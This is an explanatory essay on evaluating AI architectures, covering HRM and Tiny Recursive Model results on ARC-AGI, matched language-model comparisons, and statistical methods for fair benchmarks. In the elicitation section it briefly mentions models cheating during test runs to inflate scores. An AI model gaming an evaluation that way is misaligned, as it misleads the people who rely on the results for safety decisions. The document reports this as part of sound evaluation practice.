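ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 when the foundation tested it. The foundation called the first result impressive for such a small model but did not regard the second as meaningful progress. It considered the drop from 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 32% on the hidden ones to be on the high side of normal. Nobody had checked that the two sets were equally hard, and with 100 tasks the standard error is 4.7 points. If the model had merely overfitted to the public tasks, its score could have fallen to 10% or less.

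The foundation then replaced HRM's two networks with one ordinary transformer of equal size and left everything else in place, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gives more exact figures from the same analysis, which separate the two changes:

| | One pass | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | About the same as HRM | 35.7% |
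| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

The loop accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the two-speed design for about 3 points. Even those points may not come from the design, because HRM used more computation than the transformer, which the foundation had not tuned.

Using two passes instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one when solving puzzles still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. So the loop seems to help mainly by improving how the network is trained, and less by allowing more computation on each puzzle.

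The training data also affected the score. HRM had trained on the worked examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks on which it would be scored. The answers to the test grids stayed hidden, so this wasn't cheating. When the foundation trained the model only on the examples from those 400 tasks, it still scored 31%, about 10 points less than with the full training set. HRM had therefore learned most of what it needed from the examples in the tasks it was tested on, not from practice with other puzzles.

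The developers had also created up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. The foundation found that 300 copies gave almost the full score, and 30 gave a score within 4 points of it.

### The puzzle identifier

When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives one grid and an identifier, but not the puzzle's examples. The identifier is a code for the task and the way the developers altered it. The model stores a list of numbers for each identifier. Training on the examples adjusts this list, along with the rest of the model, until the grid and the list produce the right output. The list therefore has to indicate which rule to apply.

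The model has no trained list for a puzzle that was not in its training data, so it can't tell what to do with the grid until it has been trained on that puzzle's examples. For the hidden tasks, the foundation ran the training and solving as a single job, which took more than nine hours for the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and cost $1.48 per task. Sapient's researchers told the foundation that earlier versions had read the examples directly, which worked well with larger collections of puzzles, but that identifiers worked much better with the small amount of data in ARC.

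The identifiers also add to the model's size. Neri and colleagues counted 448.7 million parameters in HRM's table of identifiers (876,407 lists of 512 numbers each), which is 94% of the model's 476 million. The model uses only one list for any puzzle, so 27 million is a reasonable count of the parameters active at one time, but it greatly understates how many the model stores.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

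Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung, replaced HRM's two networks with a single network of two layers. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a current answer and a separate list of numbers for working on it, and improves each in turn. It scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. People usually describe it as a quarter of HRM's size, but that depends on what they count:

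| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the networks | 27.3 million | 6.8 million |
| Parameters including the identifier table | 476.0 million | 455.5 million |
| Multiplications per grid cell in one pass, roughly | 82 million | 143 million |

The last row follows from how often each model applies its networks. HRM applies networks of about 13.6 million parameters each a total of 6 times, and TRM applies a single network of 6.8 million parameters 21 times. TRM is much smaller by the first measure and about the same size by the second, but it does 1.75 times as much computation per pass.

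Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations used Sudoku puzzles, on which TRM scored 87.4% and HRM 55.0%. HRM still reached only 61.6% when it ran for more cycles and did slightly more work per pass than TRM, so extra computation doesn't explain the gap. The most important change was in training. HRM's training uses a shortcut that traces errors back through only the last two network applications, while TRM's traces them through a full cycle of seven. With HRM's shortcut, TRM scored 56.5%. Giving TRM two separate networks instead of one lowered its score by only 5 points.

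Some of these results depend heavily on the task. Replacing attention with a simpler layer that mixes fixed positions raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%. It lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6% and the large-maze score from 85.3% to 0.0%. A researcher who ran the ablation only on Sudoku might have concluded that attention was harmful.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, December 2025) examined a public version of TRM that the foundation had used for verification. Like HRM, TRM answers up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes a vote. It solved 40.00% of the public tasks with voting and 29.25% with one attempt at the original grid. Voting is a legitimate method, but anyone who compares the higher score with that of a model that answers once credits the architecture with almost 11 points that came from voting.

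When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the model a blank or wrong identifier, it solved nothing, as the design implies, because the identifier is the model's only information about the rule. They also checked the answers after each looping step, and the model scored 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the last. These results come from one trained model, but they fit the foundation's finding that loops matter more in training than in use.

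### An ordinary transformer with the same score

ARC Prize called the refinement loop the defining theme of its 2025 competition. A developer who disagreed, mvakde, published a counterexample in March 2026. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small eight-layer transformer with no looping that matched TRM on the public tasks. Training it from scratch and solving all the tasks took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, while TRM had trained for about three days on four H100s, which are far more expensive processors. The transformer also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to TRM's 7.8%.

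mvakde's ablations point to the way the model represents a puzzle. The score fell to 24% without a separate list of numbers for each task. It also fell to 24% when the model encoded each cell's position as a place in one long line instead of using a three-dimensional scheme suited to grids. Training on each task separately, instead of on all of them together, reduced it to 20%.

This shows that a model can score 44% without looping, but not that looping is useless. mvakde's transformer had a newer training algorithm and a different mix of puzzles from TRM's, so it isn't a matched control. To find out what looping contributes under the better recipe, someone would have to add a refinement loop to the same transformer, or remove the loop from TRM and retune it. The 44% is also a score on 400 public tasks, and repeated tuning against them can raise the score slightly without improving the model.

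### Pathway's BDH-CQ

In August 2026, the AI company Pathway presented another looping model, described in *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026). The model has 150 million parameters and solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks (29.5%) with two attempts per task. TRM scored higher, but BDH-CQ attempted a harder version of the problem. It has no puzzle identifiers, did not train on the evaluation tasks' examples, and can attempt a new puzzle without further training.

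The model reads a task's examples $D_1, \dots, D_K$ one after another and updates a memory $S$. It then refines a separate working state $H$ while the memory stays fixed:

$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K)$$

After the last refinement, it converts $H$ into an answer grid. It writes no intermediate text, which makes it cheap to run.

Pathway's main claim was that BDH-CQ is cheap to run. It measured 0.85 seconds of processor time per task, or $0.0007 at $3 an hour. The ARC Prize leaderboard listed GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, at 34.2% and $0.040 per task, which is 57 times as much. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduces the ratio to 11. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues give a cost of $0.00265 per task for the same 118 correct answers, without explaining the difference. At that cost and Luna's reduced price, the ratio is only 3.

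The two costs also measure different things. Pathway counted its own hardware time, while Luna's cost may reflect what OpenAI charges customers, as Pathway (2026) noted in its press release, and that price has to cover more than electricity and processors. Pathway (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that BDH-CQ is specialised for visual puzzles, while its commercial rivals are general-purpose models. Luna can also write a program or summarise a contract, so a buyer who only needs grid puzzles solved is paying for abilities they don't use.

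The scores may not be directly comparable either. The foundation normally tests commercial models on its semi-private tasks, and HRM scored 9 points lower on those than on the public tasks. BDH-CQ has a score only on the public tasks.

Pathway has better evidence that BDH-CQ's score is real than that the architecture produced it. Researchers at Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the 29.5% score without access to the model's weights, although they are co-authors of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser, who helped invent the transformer, also replicated the results, but Pathway lists him among its investors and advisors. Neither replication can show whether the architecture was responsible. The main results compare BDH-CQ with systems on the leaderboard, not with a 150-million-parameter transformer trained on the same puzzles. Outsiders can't easily train such a transformer for comparison, because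 Pathway keeps BDH-CQ's exact design and training recipe secret.

The most useful evidence in the paper comes from puzzles that Engdahl and colleagues generated after training the model. Each puzzle defined a new mapping between colours, and BDH-CQ applied it correctly in all 96 cases, so it can learn such a rule from examples alone. Sorting bars by height was harder. Given examples with two to four bars, the model was almost always right on five bars but solved only 1 of 24 puzzles with eight. BDH-CQ also solved 59% of the tasks in ConceptARC, but this is weaker evidence because ConceptARC was part of the training data.

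### What training on the test's examples earns

HRM, TRM and mvakde's transformer trained on the test's examples, which ARC-AGI gives to every solver so that it can work out the rule. A common complaint is that this counts as training on the test. However, a person works out the rule by looking at the example grids, a large language model by reading them, and HRM by adjusting its parameters, and none of them needs the hidden answers. The foundation allows the method, and HRM's 32% on tasks its developers had never seen is legitimate.

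The efficiency is also real. mvakde's 67 cents covered all of the model's training, whereas the leaderboard's costs for large language models exclude pretraining, which is enormously expensive. A laboratory studying how to learn from very little data can run hundreds of such experiments for the price of one large training run.

But a model can be very efficient at grid puzzles and have no other ability. Researchers trained separate TRMs for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the version that did best at Sudoku couldn't solve a single maze. None of these models can answer a question in words. The scores also depend on having all 400 tasks at once and time to train on them before answering. In mvakde's ablation, training on one task at a time, which is closer to how a general-purpose assistant meets new problems, cut the score by more than half.

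These results are also weak evidence of how the designs would perform as language models, and almost all the competition between architectures is in language modeling. Measuring that performance requires matched training on large amounts of text, which costs far more.

### Matched language models

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a researcher then at Meta, made two of the most careful comparisons of this kind. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, first addressed noise in benchmark scores. Academic researchers comparing designs typically train models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At that scale, changing only the random starting values or the order of the data can move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points, as much as many of the gains that papers report for new architectures.

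Allen-Zhu therefore trained small models on artificial tasks, each meant to require one skill. In one, the model reads a shuffled list of links, such as "A leads to B", and has to name the item several links after a given item without writing down the steps. On such tasks, one design may score 90% and another 5%, so random variation matters much less.

The experiments led to a small addition called a Canon layer. It mixes each token's numbers $h_t$ with those of the three tokens before it, using learned weights $w_0$ to $w_3$:

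$$h'_t = \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number has its own weight. Without Canon layers, a transformer has to use attention even to pass information between neighbouring words. Mamba2 and some other designs already contained a similar component. When Allen-Zhu removed it from Mamba2, the model did no better than gated linear attention, a simple form of linear attention that lets old entries fade. When Allen-Zhu added full Canon layers to gated linear attention, it could follow four links instead of one and overtook Mamba2. Earlier comparisons between these designs therefore partly reflected which models included this mixing.

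Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, checked the findings on ordinary text with 64 training runs. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, at a cost of about 100,000 dollars for each of the largest runs. All the models used the same data in the same order, and each design got its own search for good learning rates. The designs without attention also had equal amounts of memory and the same division of parameters between their parts. The results below are averages over 13 common benchmarks after a trillion tokens:

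| | 1.3 billion | With Canon layers | 8 billion | With Canon layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| Gated linear attention | 56.9 | 59.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, adding Canon layers moved Mamba2 from first place to last and gated linear attention from last to first. Gated DeltaNet's lead over gated linear attention had looked like evidence that its more elaborate rule for correcting what is already in its memory was useful. Once both designs had Canon layers, that lead disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters and shrank to 0.2 points at 8 billion. Much of the rule's benefit on these benchmarks therefore seems to have come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which a much simpler component can do.

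The gaps at 8 billion parameters are small, and some may be due to chance. The evidence that Canon layers help transformers is firmer, because the worst run with them beat the best run without them in all four combinations of model size and training length. Allen-Zhu, who invented the layers, had a reason to want them to succeed but does not seem to have neglected the control, an ordinary transformer. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 2.5 points higher than one that NVIDIA had trained on the same data with the same budget.

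Even a well-matched experiment can measure the wrong thing. With Canon layers added, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet both beat the transformer on the benchmark average at every size. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a person's year of birth, followed by 500 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for the year. The transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, while the models without attention were right between 72% and 98% of the time. With 2,000 tokens, none of the models without attention got above 73%.

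The transformers and the other models were also not trained under identical conditions. At the two smaller sizes, the models without attention trained on passages three or four times as long and made two to three times as many updates, with smaller batches. Allen-Zhu thinks these differences favoured the models without attention. If so, the evidence that they are weak at recall is stronger, but their lead on the benchmarks may be partly due to the training schedule.

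## How to build tests that work across architectures

Outside evaluators usually can't train a control model, so they have to judge a new architecture by testing the finished model. A test is fair to a new architecture if its questions, difficulty scale and software don't depend on how older models work. No kind of test fully achieves this, but the main kinds fail for different reasons, so evaluators can combine tests with different weaknesses.

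### Fresh and private questions

A model is very unlikely to have memorised the answer to an unpublished question. GSM1k's new arithmetic problems revealed inflated scores in this way. Keeping questions secret takes some care, because they pass through a provider's computers whenever a model takes the test. METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon, has private tasks like these. To test open-weight models, it has to find a provider that offers to keep no copy of the data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

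Keeping test questions secret doesn't fix a bad format. If a model with a new architecture loses 12 points because it handles lettered answer options poorly, it will lose them on secret questions too.

Writers who want a hard test often discard the questions that current models get right, which can bias the test against those models. Suppose an existing model and a new one can each answer 60% of a large pool of questions, and whether one answers a question correctly is independent of whether the other does. If the writers keep only the questions the existing model got wrong, it scores 0% on the final test and the new model scores 60%. Real models miss many of the same questions, so the distortion is smaller in practice, but it still favours any model the writers didn't have. Filtering questions by how well people answer them would avoid this bias.

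New questions also become less useful over time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Scores on a saturated benchmark are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Writing and checking new tasks takes so long that evaluators struggle to keep up.

### Generated tasks

A program can generate as many new questions as an evaluator wants and gradually make them harder. In the phonebook test, for example, it can invent any number of names and make the list any length. The evaluator can then plot accuracy against difficulty, which is more informative than a single score. Two models may both average 70% even though one declines slowly as the list grows and the other is perfect up to 8,000 tokens and fails beyond that.

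Testing at one difficulty setting is rarely enough. Verma gave Qwen3 models three kinds of task in texts of up to 28,000 tokens. The models retrieved single facts correctly at every length and scored 90% or above when they had to combine evidence from many places. But on tasks that required a chain of reasoning steps, the model with 8 billion parameters was already less accurate at 16,000 tokens, while those with 14 and 32 billion held up. An evaluator who varied only the length of a retrieval task would have missed this difference.

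Generated tasks are easy to train for because a developer can write a similar generator and produce a million practice examples, so a high score may reflect preparation. Making the test tasks harder than any the developer is likely to have used gives some protection. For example, after seeing up to four bars, Pathway's BDH-CQ could sort five but almost never eight. Generated tasks are also artificial, and a model that passes them may still fail at messy work. They are best for finding a specific weakness that the model's design makes likely.

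### Scales based on what a task demands

In most capability indexes, a question is hard if existing models get it wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) defines difficulty by what the question requires of whoever answers it. The paper uses written rubrics to rate each question on 18 scales, which cover kinds of knowledge and cognitive demands such as reasoning. A rating of 0 means the question makes almost no demand of that kind, and 5+ means it demands more than the rubric's hardest example.

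*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the resulting collection, called ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. These questions require 289,944 ratings in total, far too many for people to assign by hand, so a language model applies the rubrics.

An evaluator can then plot a model's success rate against the level of one demand and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues also trained an "assessor", a program that uses the ratings to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. It predicted well even on benchmarks it had not been trained on. The ratings also show what a benchmark actually tests. If most questions in a reasoning test rate high on knowledge, the test would be a poor basis for claims about reasoning.

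This is attractive for a new architecture because the ratings don't depend on any model's score or change when models improve. However, they describe demands in terms that make sense for people. A phonebook lookup would presumably get the same ratings whether the question came before or after the list, yet the order can determine whether a model with a fixed-size state succeeds. The assessor has a related limitation because it is trained on results from existing models. Evaluators would need to retrain it on a sample of the new model's answers.

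### Scales based on human working time

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes. To find this 50% horizon, METR fits a curve that can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human working time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how fast success declines on longer tasks. With a horizon of 2 hours and an invented $\beta$ of 0.7, a model should complete 27% of 8-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 17 minutes, so a quoted horizon means little without the success rate.

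The time people need for a task doesn't depend on any AI model, and an error in it affects both models in a comparison. But difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between the two. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for AI hardly rose. A new model with a time horizon of 3 minutes may therefore be only slightly behind an established one with a horizon of 30 minutes, despite the tenfold gap. A tenfold gap between 30 minutes and 5 hours reflects a much larger difference in ability.

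The tasks also became too short to measure the strongest models reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' horizons at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon significantly. METR (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

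Trends are more reliable than individual figures. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people.

METR revised the measurement in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of abilities relevant to AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR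 asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

Time horizons come mostly from software tasks with clear success criteria, so they are a limited guide to performance on other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures, though converting one scale into another may account for some of that gap. The tasks also require a model that can use a computer over many steps, so a new model without that ability, such as a small looping model for puzzles, has no time horizon.

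### Open problems with checkable solutions

An unsolved problem can't have its answer in any training data, and if a program can check the solution, the format of the answer and the style of the reasoning hardly matter. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about how hard certain polynomials are to compute that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports on his blog that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the statement given to Lean is the intended one, but that is far easier than checking the whole proof.

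A result like this is excellent evidence that a system can do original mathematics, but it is much less useful for comparing two designs. Companies seldom publish the number of failures, so readers can't tell whether a company tried one problem or a thousand. The result also depends on factors other than the design, such as the harness, the computing budget and the people who chose the problem.

Failures on open problems are almost uninformative about a model's ability. If a new model fails all 20 open problems, its true success rate on such problems could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Most models that are useful would score zero on such a test. A model that has seen little Lean code may also find a valid argument but be unable to write it in a form that Lean accepts.

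### Information left in saturated tests

Models that answer almost every question correctly can still be told apart by how they reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this on past models. For each half-year, it selected questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. It then used the new models' correct solutions to those questions to try to predict how well the new models would do on harder questions.

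In the best method, a language model compared solutions two at a time and judged which showed more ability. Across 16 models, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for giving every new model the average ability of the older ones. The other methods, which included scoring solutions one at a time and measuring features such as length, had errors of 0.86 to 1.01.

Pairwise judging failed when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, underestimating the mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest Rasch model, an error that large would turn a real 50% chance of answering a question correctly into a prediction of 5 to 11%. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the squared error, though that improvement could be due to chance.

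Those models used an existing architecture but solved problems in a new way, and the method greatly underrated them. An evaluator should expect similar errors with a new architecture. A small looping model writes only the final answer, so there would not even be a worked solution to judge.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Many published leads are too small for the number of questions behind them. Suppose two models score near 60% and an evaluator wants to detect a real gap of 5 points. If each model answers its own random sample of independent questions, the number each needs is about

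$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.48}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}500$$

Here $p$ is the typical score and $\delta$ is the gap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

Fewer questions are enough if both models answer the same ones, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, the formula becomes roughly $n = 7.85\,d/\delta^2$:

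| Questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 30% | 940 |
| 48% (unrelated answers) | 1,500 |

Two transformers trained on similar data tend to fail on the same questions, so giving both the same test reduces the number of questions needed to compare them. A model with a new architecture probably disagrees with a transformer more often, which makes that reduction smaller. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions can reliably detect a gap of about 9 points if the two models disagree on 20% of them, and about 14 points if their answers are unrelated. Detecting a 2-point gap takes almost 4,000 questions even at 20% disagreement.

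These figures assume independent questions. If a test has $m$ questions on each document and their results correlate at $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.5, 1,500 questions are worth 500.

Adding new questions to a test reduces uncertainty more than rerunning the same ones. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. Repetition reduces uncertainty only on the remaining third, although it also shows how reliable the model is.

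### Checking for unfair questions with only one or two models

A single newcomer gives very little evidence about whether a particular question breaks measurement invariance. Suppose again that incumbents of a certain ability answer a question correctly 73% of the time and equally able newcomers only 50%. If the one available newcomer gets it wrong, that result is 1.9 times as likely for an unfair question as for a fair one (50% against 27%). Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 31 newcomers of that ability, even if the question's difficulty for incumbents were known exactly. Testing hundreds of questions at once would take many more newcomers, to avoid false alarms.

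Testing ten versions of the new model from different points in its training doesn't solve the problem. The formula for related questions also applies to models, so if the versions' results correlate at 0.9, all ten provide only as much information as 1.1 independent models.

A better approach is to group questions by a feature that might matter for the new design, such as lettered options, length, or the position of the question in the prompt. The evaluator then gives both models the same questions with and without that feature. Suppose 400 exam questions produce these invented results:

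| | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| With lettered options | 74% | 58% |
| Without lettered options | 72% | 70% |

Removing the letters lowers the incumbent's score by 2 points and raises the newcomer's by 12, a difference of 14 points. If the incumbent's result changes on 12% of the questions and the newcomer's on 28%, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The evaluator has learned that the letters affect the two models differently, without having to estimate the difficulty of any question.

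An evaluator with many existing scores but little time can look for similar patterns across whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with those their capability model predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. When a model has a new architecture, large differences like these can help an evaluator decide which benchmarks to examine first, but they don't show whether the cause is an unfair test or a real weakness.

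A test with four hundred questions can measure one model precisely and still show little about its architecture. Testing a second model of the same design, trained by another team on different data, would show more about the architecture than adding another thousand questions.

### How to report a comparison

A comparison should include two results for each model: one from a common condition, with the same harness, tools and limits for every model, and one from a condition that the model's maker chooses. The common condition stops a company from raising its score with better software, while the maker's condition reveals when the common harness suits only one design. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 are much more useful together than either is alone.

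The maker should choose the model's settings using practice questions that are not in the test. Otherwise it can try many settings on the test and keep the one that scores highest by luck. For both conditions, the report should give the cost per task, the number of attempts, the tools, the token limit and the share of answers that reached that limit.

A test report should also name the software that runs the model. Verma cites a survey in which the same model weights' GSM8K scores differed by up to 16.6 points across five such programs. Among the papers the survey examined that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the program. Sometimes only one program supports a new architecture, so nobody can check its results by running the model in another.

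Verma also recommends stating what a comparison can't establish. In one test, with the same software and hardware, the transformer Qwen3-8B processed prompts 2.65 to 5.16 times as fast as the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, but the hybrid could hold 3.81 times as many tokens in memory. These results can help someone choose between the two models. But the models also differ in size, training and tokenizer, so it would take an ablation, not this comparison, to show that full attention is faster than a hybrid design.

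The number of attempts needs particular care. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, and calculated how well a system could do if it always picked a correct answer whenever one existed:

| Answers available | Average score | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One from the best single model | 82.4% | $0.17 |
| One from each of 21 models | 91.7% | $0.93 |
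| Ten from each of 21 models | 95.2% | $9.34 |

The paper's subtitle says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is the average reduction in errors, and it requires 55 times the cost and a perfect judge that costs nothing. On multiple-choice tests, such a judge makes the result almost meaningless. Ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time, so the reported 100% on GPQA Diamond is unsurprising.

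The result is more convincing for tasks whose answers are hard to guess. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which involves working at a command line, the score rose from 40.8% to 74.2%. Tests can often identify a working solution to these tasks. So single runs understate what a system can achieve with several attempts and a good checker.

The same data suggest another measure of a new model's value: the share of questions that only it solved. Fowler and colleagues cite earlier work in which secondary models gave correct answers that no other model gave on 10 to 30% of prompts. A new model with a lower average could therefore still improve a system that uses several models. A report should include this share, preferably measured over repeated runs, since some of those successes will be luck.

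### Guarding against a score that is too low

The important figure for a safety decision is the highest score that someone could realistically get from the model. METR therefore spends time on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. It tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Then it runs each main task six times and checks whether the model had enough tokens. Its staff also look for runs in which the model cheated, which would inflate the score. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

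Evaluators need to work harder to find good test settings for a new architecture, because nobody yet knows which ones suit it. They can run the model in at least two harnesses, including the maker's, and use the higher score. If the score is still rising at the largest token limit tested, that limit is too low. If the weights will be public, the test should also include fine-tuning the model on similar tasks.

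A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is incapable of a dangerous task. If a model fails 60 independent dangerous tasks, with one attempt at each, its true success rate could still be almost 5%. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Many more attempts per task would narrow this uncertainty, as would easier versions of the tasks. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in an attack is much closer to succeeding than one that fails at the first, though both score zero.

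### Testing an invented newcomer

Suppose a company releases a model with 30 billion parameters, a fixed-size state and no attention. The company reports that it scores 90% on a well-known mathematics benchmark, where an established model at a similar price scores 85%. On a multiple-choice exam, the new model scores 58% and the established model scores 74%.

The evaluator starts with the checks that are cheap and could change the most. Reading 50 answers and counting those cut off by the token limit takes a morning. Next come the exam questions without letters, a phone number lookup and new mathematics problems. The two exam rows repeat the results from the 400 questions above, and the other results are also invented:

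| Test | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Exam with lettered options | 74% | 58% |
| Exam without lettered options | 72% | 70% |
| Lookup in 64,000 tokens, question last | 97% | 31% |
| Lookup in 64,000 tokens, question first | 98% | 96% |
| 630 new mathematics problems | 83% | 76% |

Without the letters, the new model's deficit on the exam shrinks from 16 points to 2, so most of it came from the format. If the deficit had remained, the evaluator would have concluded that it probably reflected weaker knowledge.

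The lookup results show a real limitation, but users can partly avoid it. The model would be a bad choice for answering unplanned questions about a long contract it has already processed, but it could work well for searching a stream of text for something specified in advance.

The newcomer led the incumbent by 5 points on the public benchmark but trails it by 7 on the new mathematics problems. If the models disagree on 20% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the deficit is probably real. The public benchmark had overstated the newcomer's ability relative to the incumbent's, perhaps because the newcomer had memorised some of the problems or trained on similar ones. Giving both models the same fine-tuning before another test would help to separate these explanations. If the newcomer had kept its lead on the new problems, the evaluator would have had good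 reason to take its mathematical ability seriously.

The evaluator then gives both models 100 software tasks under two conditions, with one attempt per task:

| | Incumbent, common harness | Newcomer, common harness | Incumbent, maker's harness | Newcomer, maker's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 48% | 22% | 55% | 47% |
| Cost per task | $1.10 | $0.40 | $1.60 | $0.70 |
| Tools | Command line | Command line | Command line, web search | Command line |
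| Runs that hit the token limit | 2% | 31% | 1% | 3% |

The newcomer's score more than doubles with its maker's harness, probably because almost a third of its runs hit the token limit with the common harness (last row). The remaining 8-point gap with the incumbent is too small to interpret with 100 tasks, because the standard error is over 5 points if the models disagree on 30% of them. The incumbent also had web search. A buyer might reasonably choose the newcomer for its price. If a safety policy required extra safeguards above 40%, the evaluator should use the 47% score from the maker's harness, even though the model scored well below the threshold with the common harness.

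Measuring the model's time horizon would be worthwhile next, now that the evaluator has a working harness. Open mathematical problems could wait, since a model that fails a quarter of ordinary new problems would almost certainly solve none of them.

These tests can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the company's data and training. They also can't show whether a larger version would lose more to recall problems or overcome them, or how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning that suited it. The company could answer part of this by training a small transformer and a small version of its own model on the same data and publishing both sets of scores.
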